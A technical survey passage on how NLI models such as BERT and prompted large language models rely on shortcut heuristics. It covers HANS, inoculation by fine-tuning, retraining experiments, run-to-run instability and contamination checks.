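BERT classified 93.8% of the original film reviews and 84.2% of the reversed versions correctly. If the 93.8% also holds for the reviews that the researchers edited, the share of pairs in which BERT got both versions right should exceed the share in which it got both wrong by 78.0 points (93.8 + 84.2 − 100). It got both right in 77.8% of pairs, so it got both wrong in practically none. Nearly all its mistakes therefore consisted of giving the same answer to a review and its reversed version.

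The same behaviour appears in DecisionPivot. Guessing at random would give 39.6% item accuracy and 16.1% pair accuracy. All 40 of the specialised decision models scored above 39.6% by item, but 19 of them were below 16.1% by pair. Some of these models could not process long inputs, and missing answers counted as wrong. Otherwise the natural explanation is that they often gave the same answer to every case in a group. (The company behind the benchmark, StartLux, also makes the two decision models with the highest pair accuracy, so independent tests would be valuable.)

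Scoring by pair defeats some shortcuts. In a family about changes to contracts, a reader who ignores the facts of the case gets 66.7% of the items right but only one of the 201 groups fully right, because the facts differ within each group. Pair scoring offers much less protection against the schema shortcut. That rule makes 50 mistakes across 300 pairs, so it fails at most 50 pairs and its pair accuracy is at least 83%. The planted error usually shows up in the schema check, so the rule's answer usually changes with the altered detail even though the rule ignores the request.

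Pair accuracy can also be too strict for some purposes. Perplexity Decider, one of the stronger models, gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 for the lower shipping fee and 0.84 for the higher one. The difference was in the right direction, but the model answered yes both times. Across 2,400 yes/no pairs, it gave "yes" a higher probability on the item where "yes" was correct in 92.3% of pairs, but answered both items correctly in only 74.1%. Replacing the 0.5 cut-off with the best single cut-off raised the second figure only to 74.2%. In many of the failed pairs, then, the changed detail affected the model's probabilities, but not enough to change its answer.

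## Where a failure comes from: training data, chance or architecture

A low score on a diagnostic set can have several causes, and the score alone is not enough to identify which one applies. The training data may not have shown that the tested feature matters, or the architecture may be unable to represent that feature. The failure may also be due to chance, in which case another training run with the same architecture and data could have produced a model that passes. Each cause needs a different remedy. Researchers have tried to tell them apart mainly by training models further on diagnostic items and by repeating the same training many times. The work described here dates almost entirely from 2019 to 2022 and concerns models fine-tuned for a single task.

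### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed taking a model that scores well on an ordinary test but badly on a diagnostic set, and continuing its training on up to 1,000 diagnostic items. They then retest it on both sets, using diagnostic items it has not seen. The performance gap is the difference between the two scores before this extra training. If a model scores 75% on the ordinary test and 45% on the diagnostic set, the gap is 30 points, and a rise to 72% on the diagnostic set closes 90% of it.

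Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- **The gap closes and the original score holds.** The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind, and the model could learn from them once it had some.
- **Neither score changes.** The model has a fundamental weakness, because it cannot adapt even after seeing such items.
- **The original score falls**, whatever happens to the diagnostic score. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because their labels have different proportions or because one contains an artifact that the other lacks.

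They tried this with ESIM and DA on five of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. They also tried it on Adversarial SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension by adding a misleading sentence to the end of a passage.

| Diagnostic set | Gap after inoculation | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap ("and true is true") | ESIM closed over 90% with 100 items | Held |
| Negation ("and false is not true") | ESIM closed over 90% with 100 items | Held |
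| Spelling errors | Little change | Held |
| Length mismatch ("and true is true" five times in the premise) | Little change | Held |
| Numerical reasoning | Closed entirely, with 100 items for ESIM and 750 for DA | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | BiDAF, a reading comprehension model, closed over 60% with 400 items | Fell by 7% |

A hundred items are less than 0.03% of the MNLI training set, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the overlap and negation tests expose easily filled gaps in MNLI rather than an inability to handle meaning.

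### Other explanations for each outcome

A model can close the gap without learning anything about negation. Every item in the negation test ends with the same five words, so the model can pass by learning to ignore them, while still doing as well as before on MNLI. A closed gap therefore shows that the test is easy to learn, but it doesn't show that the model would now handle "not" correctly in other sentences.

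In numerical reasoning, the model very likely learned a shortcut. Liu and colleagues counted how many items a model could get right just from where "more than" or "less than" appears, and found 6,233 of 7,596, or 82%. (They pair a phrase in the hypothesis with "neutral" and one in the premise with "entailment", the reverse of how Naik and colleagues describe the items. They may have swapped the premise and hypothesis, which would not affect the count.) Liu and colleagues think it unlikely that a model learned arithmetic from so few examples, and they take the fall in the original score as a sign that the set covers only one narrow aspect of numerical reasoning.

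That sign is unreliable, however, because a shortcut lowers the original score only if the model also applies it to ordinary items. If the diagnostic sentences are easy to recognise, a model can learn a special rule for them and leave its other answers unchanged.

Adversarial SQuAD has a similar weakness, because the misleading sentence always comes last. Its creators had already shown that models trained on it can learn to ignore the last sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) examines the suspicion that inoculation overfits a model to artifacts in the diagnostic set, and notes that earlier follow-up work had studied NLI much more than question answering.

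When neither score changes, the cause may be the number of new examples used in training or the training settings. Liu and colleagues stopped training once accuracy on the original development data had failed to improve for five rounds, and a model could reach that point before it had learned the new examples. ESIM also had little room to improve on length mismatch, since it started only 2.5 points below its original score. The result for spelling errors is stronger. A misspelled word is unfamiliar to a model that stores whole words, so Liu and colleagues also tested a version of ESIM that reads individual letters, and it adapted no better.

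Researchers have interpreted the third outcome in two ways. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied inoculation to a version of RoBERTa trained on inferences from tables. After fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered items, the model did better on difficult altered items but worse on the original tests. Liu and colleagues would look for an artifact or a narrow diagnostic set. The 2021 study treats the result as a shortcoming of the model, arguing that a model that reasons properly should handle both kinds of item, at least after fine-tuning. Choosing between these interpretations requires examining the items, because the scores are consistent with both.

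### Choosing a model that keeps its original skill

The score on the original test can also fall because of how researchers choose which result to report. Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates, which control how much each training step changes a model's weights, and reported the one with the best diagnostic score. Suppose one learning rate gives 99% on the diagnostic set and 70% on the original test, while another gives 95% and 83%. Choosing by diagnostic score selects the first and suggests that the two skills conflict, even though the second result shows that they hardly do.

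Richardson and colleagues changed the selection rule for their semantic fragments. For each number of fragment items, from 50 to 3,000, they trained versions *M*₁ to *M*ⱼ of the same model with different settings and chose

*M*\* = argmax over *M* in {*M*₁, …, *M*ⱼ} of ½ [*S*_frag(*M*) + *S*_orig(*M*)],

where *S*_frag is the score on the fragment and *S*_orig the score on the original task. In the example, the averages are 84.5 and 89, so the rule picks the second setting. They call the method lossless inoculation, though the formula does not guarantee that nothing is lost. A gain of ten points on the fragment outweighs a loss of nine on the original task. They mention an alternative that avoids this, which is to maximise the fragment score among models whose original score is not much worse than the best available.

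The table gives accuracy in percent after this procedure, averaged over the fragments in each group.

| Model | Logic (six fragments) | Monotonicity (two fragments) | MNLI | Change on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0 | 97.8 | 83.7 | −1.3 |
| ESIM | 86.4 | 96.5 | 72.0 | −5.9 |
| DA | 71.7 | 93.5 | 66.1 | −6.7 |

Before retraining, which took minutes, BERT scored 47.3% on logic and 62.8% on monotonicity. Richardson and colleagues suggest that developers can fill a gap in a model's abilities by generating training data that targets the gap, as long as they check what the model loses on other tasks.

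DA ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "John is taller than Gordon" from "Gordon is taller than John". Richardson and colleagues attribute its failure to master comparatives to this limit, a good example of a failure that comes from the architecture.

Yet DA scored 93.5% on monotonicity, where word order should matter too. "All dogs saw some cats" entails "All poodles saw some cats", but "All cats saw some dogs" does not entail "All cats saw some poodles". Both pairs contain the same words, so DA must give them the same answer. A model can therefore classify most of the monotonicity items without knowing which noun each quantifier applies to. BERT scored only 4.3 points higher, so its 97.8% is weak evidence that it learned to reason about quantifiers. BERT's 26-point lead over DA on the logic fragments is more informative. Richardson and colleagues leave open how far models trained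 on narrow fragments can generalise beyond them.

### Retraining on HANS-like items

McCoy and colleagues used many more examples and mixed them into the training data from the start. They added 30,000 new items to MNLI, about 8% of its size. These items came from the same 30 subcases as HANS, but none of them appear in HANS. Before this, none of the four models had scored above 16% on the conflicting items for any heuristic. The table gives their accuracy afterwards, in percent.

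| Model | Conflicting: lexical overlap | Conflicting: subsequence | Conflicting: constituent | MNLI before | MNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 26 | 74 | 100 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ESIM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| SPINN | 90 | 100 | 100 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84.1 | 84.4 |

All the models still scored at least 92% on the supporting items, so they had not simply switched to answering "non-entailment". On MNLI, BERT and ESIM each gained 0.3 points, while SPINN lost 3.1 and DA lost 6.4.

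DA, which has no access to word order, again serves as a control. It scored 100% on the conflicting constituent items and 96% on the supporting ones. The labels of those items depend on particular words, such as "probably" as opposed to "certainly", so a model can get them right by learning a list of words, without considering sentence structure. The lexical overlap items do require word order, and on those items ESIM's rise from 1% to 100% is a real difference from DA.

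But perfect scores on 30 familiar patterns could still come from memorising the patterns. To check this, McCoy and colleagues ran five further experiments. In each, they left six of the 30 subcases out of the added items, then tested the models on those six. For six constructions, they left out both the conflicting and the supporting version. The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of BERT trained on MNLI alone and of BERT trained on MNLI and the remaining subcases.

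| Construction left out | Conflicting: MNLI alone | Conflicting: with added items | Supporting: MNLI alone | Supporting: with added items | Average of both: MNLI alone | Average of both: with added items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases (lexical overlap) | 25 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 62.5 | 98.5 |
| Relative clauses (lexical overlap) | 18 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 58.5 | 92 |
| Adverbs ("probably", "certainly") | 8 | 84 | 100 | 96 | 54 | 90 |
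| Clauses after a verb ("said that", "remembered that") | 22 | 98 | 99 | 43 | 60.5 | 70.5 |
| Main clauses beside an "unless" or "although" clause | 0 | 17 | 100 | 97 | 50 | 57 |
| Clauses after "unless" or "because" | 50 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 75 | 51.5 |

For the top three constructions in the table, BERT improved greatly on conflicting items and lost almost nothing on supporting ones, so it had evidently learned something beyond the patterns in its training data. The last row is the worst result, although its score on conflicting items is the highest and would look like a complete success on its own. BERT now rejected nearly every inference of this kind, including the valid one from "Because the banker ran" to "The banker ran", and it distinguished valid inferences from invalid ones less well than before retraining.

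Passives give the clearest sign of memorised patterns. When the added items included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. It no longer accepted that "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors." McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned to label every passive premise as non-entailment. The reverse experiment fits this explanation. When the added items included entailed passives but no non-entailed ones, BERT scored 0% on non-entailed passives, though it had also scored 0% on them before.

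The last check used a 2018 test set by Dasgupta and colleagues, which contains comparatives such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", paired with the same sentence with the animals swapped. HANS has no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. Adding the HANS-like items to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on the conflicting comparatives from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on supporting items stayed at 100% for both lengths. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to most HANS sentences being short. A model that had learned a general rule about word order should depend less on length, although long sentences are also harder to process.

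Nor do these experiments cover the whole of a model's reliance on overlap. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) defines word overlap as a ratio,

|*h* ∩ *p*| / |*h*|,

the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. The ratio is 1 for every HANS item. It is only 1/4 for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", although this is an entailment. A model might treat low overlap as a sign of non-entailment, and neither HANS nor retraining on similar items would detect or correct that habit.

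### A few hundred examples of one construction

Thirty thousand training items are too many to show whether BERT learned about word order from them or already represented it and learned only that it matters for inference. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. Under what they call the missed connection hypothesis, BERT already represents the relevant syntax, but training on MNLI doesn't teach it to use that syntax for the task. A few examples of one construction should then be enough, and the benefit should spread to other constructions. If BERT lacks the representation, it should need many examples and improve only on the construction in those examples.

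Min and colleagues made their examples from MNLI instead of the HANS templates. A program took hypotheses such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and swapped subject and object to produce "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". It used the original sentence as the premise and the swapped one as the hypothesis, and labeled the pair non-entailment. Some labels were wrong, since "The buyer met the seller" suggests that the seller met the buyer. The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained BERT 15 times with each set.

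Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%, while accuracy on the conflicting lexical overlap items in HANS rose from 28% to 73% with the largest set of added pairs. On subject-object swaps, accuracy reached 53% with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405, about 0.1% of the training data. BERT also improved on constructions absent from the added pairs, from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on relative clauses. These gains support the missed connection hypothesis for much of what HANS tests. They are harder to explain by memorised templates, because the added sentences differ from HANS in vocabulary and some of their grammar.

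Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. In every added pair, the two sentences contain almost the same words and the label is non-entailment, so a model could become more reluctant to answer "entailment" whenever overlap is high. Accuracy on the supporting items did fall, as it would if this explanation were right. As a control, Min and colleagues shuffled the words of both sentences, which brought no improvement. However, they gave the shuffled pairs random labels, so the control does not test the effect of many overlapping pairs with the same label.

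The passives are evidence against a general reluctance of this kind. The sentences in each passive pair also share nearly all their words, but BERT reached only 13% on the conflicting pairs. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may lack a strong enough representation of the passive and would need far more examples. The results of retraining on HANS-like items are consistent with that. BERT mastered passives when the added data contained about a thousand examples of each kind, and failed when one kind was missing.

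### One hundred versions of the same model

The comparisons so far varied the training data, but in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen kept it fixed. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the classifier, the small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels.

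On the MNLI development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the items, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items. On conflicting lexical overlap items in HANS, the scores ranged from 5% to 55%. The table shows these scores by subcase, along with those of the single BERT model in the original HANS study (accuracy in percent).

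| Conflicting subcase | Original HANS study | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0 | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrases | 25 | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clauses | 18 | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunctions | 39 | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passives | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

BERT's original score of 0% on subject-object swaps is at the very bottom of the range across the 100 runs, and another run of the same training could have got most of them right. Its 0% on passives, however, is typical. So is its failure to recognize that "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" leaves open whether the doctors resigned. No run exceeded 3% on sentences of that kind. The main conclusion of the HANS study also holds up, because even the best of the 100 models scored far lower on items that conflict with the heuristics than on items that support them.

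The variation between identical runs also helps in judging retraining. BERT's gain of 0.3 points on MNLI is well within that variation, but the gains on the constructions that McCoy and colleagues left out of the retraining data are mostly too large to be explained by it. For example, the retrained BERT reached 97% on prepositional phrases and 98% on clauses after a verb, whereas the best of the 100 ordinary models scored 76% and 42%.

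McCoy, Min and Linzen think the variation arises because many different solutions fit MNLI about equally well, and BERT is not strongly biased toward any of them. If so, the failure does not come from the data or the architecture alone. Both leave several solutions open, and small chance differences in training determine which one the model learns. Better data could narrow the choice, and so could a model with a stronger built-in tendency to use sentence structure.

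### Why diagnostic scores vary more than ordinary ones

The instability also appears in models other than BERT and on test sets other than HANS. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained each of several models ten times and tested them on many diagnostic sets. Scores on SNLI and MNLI varied little between runs. The best and worst runs of the same model differed by about ten points on the numerical stress test and about four points on HANS as a whole. Averaging over all 30 HANS subcases hides most of the variation.

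Scores also jumped during a single run, sometimes sharply from one saved version of the model to the next. Developers usually choose which version to keep by its score on ordinary validation data. Scores on the ordinary datasets rose and fell together during training, with correlations above 0.95, but they had low correlations with scores on many diagnostic sets. Choosing the version with the best MNLI score therefore does little to find one that performs well on those diagnostic sets.

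Zhou and colleagues trace most of the instability to correlated items. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if a run gets item *i* right and 0 otherwise. The variance of the accuracy on *N* items is then

Var(accuracy) = (1 / *N*²) × [ Σ Var(*c*ᵢ) + Σ (over *i* ≠ *j*) Cov(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) ].

The first sum measures how much the answers to single items vary from run to run, and the second measures how much the answers to different items vary together. Suppose a subcase has 1,000 items, and a run has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If the items are independent, accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 points across runs. If every pair of items has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 16 points. If each run gets all the items right or all of them wrong, it is 50 points. Across the 100 BERT models, accuracy on subject-object swaps had a standard deviation of 17 points.

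Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers report both sums and build sets with more varied language. In a diagnostic set, though, the correlation between items is partly intended, because each subcase tests one rule. The variation is then a real difference between models. Adding items from the same template will not reduce it, but more training runs will show how large it is.

### Whether the runs fall into distinct groups

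The 100 BERT models could differ by degrees, or training could lead them to a few distinct solutions. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this with the same 100 models. A model's weights are a long list of numbers, so one can mix two models *A* and *B* by taking a weighted average of each number:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

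They moved α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured the loss of each mixture on MNLI validation data. The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If it stays low all the way, the two models are linearly connected. If it rises in between, there is a barrier, whose height is

max over α of [ *L*(θ(α)) − (α*L*(θ_A) + (1 − α)*L*(θ_B)) ].

Juneja and colleagues first compared the five models that did best on conflicting lexical overlap items with the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected, but barriers tended to separate the two groups. The researchers then sorted all the models into two clusters by a refined version of barrier height, without using HANS scores. The large cluster averaged 30.1% on the conflicting lexical overlap items, and the small one, which had 12 models, averaged 9.6%.

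In their interpretation, models in the small cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the large cluster use syntax but follow the constituent heuristic. The small cluster tended to score better on conflicting constituent items. DA's perfect score on those items after retraining fits this reading, because it shows that the items can be solved without word order. But "aware of syntax" is relative, since an average of 30.1% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. The large cluster also has a standard deviation of 11 points, so cluster membership accounts for only part of the variation.

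The clusters may also reflect the overall quality of the models. Juneja and colleagues argue against this because all 12 models in the small cluster are at least 1.3 standard deviations below the large cluster's mean on the HANS items, but only 1 standard deviation below it on MNLI. However, the two clusters' averages are further apart on MNLI (84.4% and 83.9%, or 2.5 standard deviations) than on the HANS items (1.9 standard deviations), which also allows the opposite conclusion. The half-point difference on MNLI is large compared with the variation between runs. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the barriers and the MNLI scores on the same data, which could strengthen the link between the two.

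More training of the same kind does not seem to move a model out of its group. Juneja and colleagues followed models trained to recognise questions with the same meaning, which also formed two clusters. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the cluster that generalised better, while those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. Changing the training procedure had more effect on the NLI models. When Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier alone before adjusting the rest of BERT, the barriers shrank and the models no longer divided clearly into clusters, though scores on the HANS items shifted only slightly.

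RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers trained it for longer and on about ten times as much text, with slightly different settings. After fine-tuning on MNLI, RoBERTa models did significantly better than BERT on the conflicting lexical overlap items and formed no clear clusters. Pretraining therefore also affects how models do on these items. BERT's failures on them cannot come from its architecture alone, and MNLI's lack of counterexamples does not make them inevitable.

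## Fragment tests on large language models

BERT had learned the entailment task from MNLI, so McCoy and colleagues could count how often word overlap went with entailment in that dataset before testing the model. Nobody can do this for a large language model that answers from a prompt. Such a model learns from an enormous amount of general text, usually followed by training on instructions and people's preferences, and its developers rarely publish the data. A tester can check for a heuristic suspected from older models, but has no counts to predict it from and no obvious source to trace it to if the model follows it.

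The wording of a prompt and any solved examples in it can change the score even when the model stays the same. Sets such as HANS have also been on the public internet for years, so a model may have been trained on their items or similar ones.

### HANS without fine-tuning

One of the first very large models tested on HANS was MT-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model that Microsoft and NVIDIA described in 2022. With no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot), it scored 51.6%, where guessing gives 50%. One example raised this to 60.0% and several raised it to 73.2%. GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, stayed between 50% and 55% throughout.

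Not all of MT-NLG's gain came from better use of syntax. Without examples, the model assigned only about 70% of the probability to the two permitted answers, "True" and "False", and strongly favored one of them, which is enough to keep a score near 50%. Two examples corrected much of this. Changing only the labels of those two examples also raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73%, and using more examples and moving the cut-off between the answers raised it to 78.6%.

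They published a score for each subcase, using 32 examples and adjusted probabilities. The table shows the average score for each heuristic alongside BERT's scores from 2019, all in percent.

| Heuristic | MT-NLG, supporting | MT-NLG, conflicting | BERT, supporting | BERT, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 64 | 98 | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 84 | 61 | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 76 | 70 | 98 | 16 |

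On lexical overlap, MT-NLG erred by rejecting valid inferences, whereas BERT erred by accepting invalid ones. For sentences with conjunctions, MT-NLG rejected 99% of the invalid inferences but accepted only 46% of the valid ones. Its near-perfect scores on invalid inferences therefore partly reflect a general tendency not to answer "entailment" on these items. The results on passive sentences are better evidence of progress. MT-NLG rejected 95% of the invalid inferences and accepted 75% of the valid ones, whereas none of the 100 fine-tuned BERT models rejected more than 4% of the invalid ones.

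GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, also had mixed results. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) reports that GPT-3, given a few examples, scored lower than fine-tuned models on ordinary tests but clearly higher on adversarial ones. According to a survey, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), the fine-tuned models were BERT and RoBERTa, and the adversarial tests included HANS. GPT-3 may have done better on the adversarial tests because it was never trained on hundreds of thousands of MNLI pairs in which relying on overlap nearly always gives the right answer. It still scored much higher on items that support the subsequence and constituent heuristics than on items that conflict with them.

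*Lost in Inference* extended the comparison to three Llama 3.1 models (8, 70 and 405 billion weights) and three Mistral models. All six were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The prompt listed the possible answers by letter, and the letter the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. The paper plots the HANS results as curves without giving exact figures. The models did poorly without examples in the prompt. One example helped a great deal, the gains became small after three or four, and accuracy levelled off at about ten. The larger models in each family did better than the smaller ones.

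### Shortcut Suite

The most detailed test of prompted models on these heuristics comes from Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*. Their Shortcut Suite covers six shortcuts. For the three HANS heuristics they took 3,000 items each from HANS, half of them supporting and half conflicting. For the other three they altered a balanced sample of 3,000 MNLI pairs:

- **Negation:** they added a true statement with a negation word to the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red".
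- **Position:** they added a phrase such as "red is red" five times at the start or end of one of the sentences.
- **Style:** a program rewrote the premise in the style of the Bible.

They tested eight chat models, which are further trained to follow instructions, on these items in four ways. The prompt included either no examples or three from MNLI, and the model either answered directly or first wrote out its reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives some of the results for direct answers, in percent.

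| Model | Examples | MNLI sample | Lexical overlap: supporting / conflicting | Subsequence: supporting / conflicting | Constituent: supporting / conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none | 85.6 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | none | 76.2 | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | none | 56.7 | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | three | 61.7 | 93.3 / 38.7 | 91.3 / 23.3 | 96.7 / 9.3 |
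| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | none | 54.3 | 99.0 / 42.2 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 95.9 / 0.8 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | three | 57.8 | 100.0 / 3.6 | 99.8 / 3.1 | 99.6 / 1.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | three | 35.6 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

The last two rows show almost the same results on HANS, but the results need different explanations. ChatGLM3 scored 35.6% on MNLI, about what a model would score by answering "entailment" to everything, since the three labels are equally common. It evidently did much the same on HANS, so its results there aren't evidence of an overlap heuristic. LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 57.8% on MNLI, so it did vary its answers on ordinary pairs, but it settled on "entailment" for the HANS items. The heuristics predict this behaviour, although HANS sentences also differ from MNLI sentences in length and style.

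Yuan and colleagues measure reliance on a shortcut by how far a model's accuracy falls from the MNLI sample to the conflicting items. For the constituent heuristic, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy falls 52.4 points, from 61.7% to 9.3%, when the model is given three examples. But the MNLI sample covers three labels, while the correct answer to every conflicting item is non-entailment. Any change that makes a model predict "entailment" more often therefore lowers its accuracy on the conflicting items and raises it on the supporting items.

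A fairer measure is the share of valid inferences that a model accepts minus the share of invalid ones that it accepts:

acceptance gap = (supporting accuracy) + (conflicting accuracy) − 100.

The gap is 100 for a perfect model and 0 for one that treats valid and invalid inferences alike. On the constituent items, GPT-3.5-Turbo has a gap of 8 points without examples and 6 with them. It barely distinguished valid from invalid inferences in either condition, and the examples mainly made it answer "entailment" more often. Without examples, GPT-4's gaps are 97, 69 and 77 points for the three heuristics in the table's order, far above those of any other model in the original comparison.

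By the same measure, chain-of-thought prompting, which Yuan and colleagues recommend for reducing reliance on shortcuts, has mixed results. In one of their main examples, LLaMA2-Chat-13B's accuracy on conflicting constituent items rose from 0.8% to 41.7% when it wrote out its reasoning, but its accuracy on the supporting items fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, so its gap stayed slightly below zero. Gemini-Pro's gap on the same items rose from 25 to 34 points. GPT-4's rose from 77 to 90 on the constituent items but fell from 69 to 59 on the subsequence items.

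A model's written reasoning lets a tester see some mistakes directly. In one published case, the premise is "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis is that the professor recommended them. Gemini-Pro wrote that the two sentences were syntactically identical and answered "entailment". In another case, a model rewrote "The doctors that believed the managers" as doctors who believed *that* the managers had done something, and reasoned from that misreading.

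The drops on the negation, position and style tests are easier to interpret because those items keep MNLI's three labels. Without examples or written reasoning, GPT-4 fell from 85.6% to 54.3% on negation, 67.4% on position and 70.0% on style. It also answered "contradiction" more often when the hypothesis had an added negation, as expected from the old artifact. The style result is less certain because a program that rewrites a premise can also change what follows from it.

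### Which examples the prompt contains

Yuan and colleagues found that examples often hurt, while *Lost in Inference* found that they helped a great deal. The two studies used different models, answer formats and examples. *Lost in Inference* drew its examples at random from the benchmarks' development or training data, whereas Yuan and colleagues mostly used MNLI pairs, in which high overlap usually means entailment. Yuan and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo with examples from the diagnostic sets themselves. The table gives the resulting acceptance gaps, in points.

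| Examples in the prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 17 | 8 |
| From MNLI | 32 | 15 | 6 |
| From HANS | 77 | 38 | 17 |

The HANS examples helped the model on all three heuristics when both halves of the test are counted. Yuan and colleagues conclude that even matching examples leave the model worse off than none, but this is true only of the conflicting subsequence and constituent items.

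The developers of MT-NLG normally drew a prompt's examples from subcases other than the one they were testing. When they lifted this restriction, accuracy rose substantially as they added examples, because the prompt became more likely to contain the construction being tested. Similarly, when BERT was trained on HANS-like items, it did best on constructions it had seen. A few-shot score on a diagnostic set therefore means little unless the tester reports where the examples came from.

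### Model size and newer models

Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models rely more on shortcuts when they answer directly, but their results only partly support this. With three examples, accuracy on conflicting lexical overlap items falls from 75.3% to 48.5% to 3.6% as model size increases across the LLaMA2 family. Without examples, the three models score 40.0%, 42.2% and 40.7%, and the largest does best on the conflicting subsequence and constituent items. GPT-4 is also the strongest model in the study. In the later LLaMA3 family, the larger model was better on lexical overlap but much worse on conflicting constituent items (11.1% against 40.1%, without examples). *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), which tested models on tasks that depend on syntax, also found large differences between models that size did not fully explain. Models trained on code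 made better use of the examples.

These models are now two or more generations old, and it is hard to say how their successors would do. Literature searches found no HANS score for any leading model of 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. Researchers still use HANS, mainly to test ways of removing shortcuts from small fine-tuned models. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinary BERT model scored 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the conflicting lexical overlap items, about the same as in 2019. A new training method raised these scores to 63.8% and 54.3%, though the second had a standard deviation of 19 points across three runs. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also tested fine-tuned models on HANS.

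There is some indirect evidence that prompted models rely on word overlap. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 2024 model, did best on the inference datasets whose premises and hypotheses were most alike in wording. The datasets differ in other ways too, so a controlled test is needed to tell whether the similar wording explains the result.

### Whether the model has seen the test

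*Lost in Inference* includes a check for contamination, which means the presence of test items in the training data. It marks how much of each item consists of eight-token sequences that also occur in the training text. Items above a chosen threshold count as contaminated, and the benefit to the model is

estimated performance gain = (accuracy on all items) − (accuracy on uncontaminated items).

If a model has memorised answers, its score should fall when the contaminated items are removed, so the gain from contamination should be positive. Hardly any HANS items shared a sequence with the training text that would mark them as contaminated, so there was almost nothing to remove.

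The check is reassuring but narrower than it seems. It used two models that the researchers trained from scratch on two trillion tokens of their own data mix, not the released Llama and Mistral models. The smaller one never rose above chance on HANS, so there was no inflated score to detect. An eight-token match is also long for HANS. "The doctors visited the lawyer" has five words, so a match would usually have to extend into the hypothesis. The check could therefore miss copies that store the two sentences in another layout.

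A model can also score better on a test without having seen any of its items, as BERT did on HANS after training on other items from the same templates. Such items are public too, and many papers explain the constructions and print the correct labels. Generating fresh sentences from the old templates would stop a model from relying on memorised answers, but it could still use memorised patterns. To prevent that, a tester needs new constructions or a fragment whose difficulty can be increased, such as the satisfiability problems.

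### Answering from memory instead of the premise

Large models can also accept a hypothesis because it matches the many facts they learned in training, regardless of the premise. This shortcut hardly arises with HANS, whose sentences describe anonymous lawyers and doctors. McKenna, Li and colleagues tested for it in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), using LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B.

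McKenna and colleagues first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, without showing it a premise. They then paired the hypothesis with a randomly chosen premise about the same people or things, so the premise almost never entailed it. The models were roughly twice as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they had called the hypothesis true beforehand. The researchers also replaced the names in valid inferences with others of the same type. The models then recognised fewer of the inferences, although the logic was unchanged.

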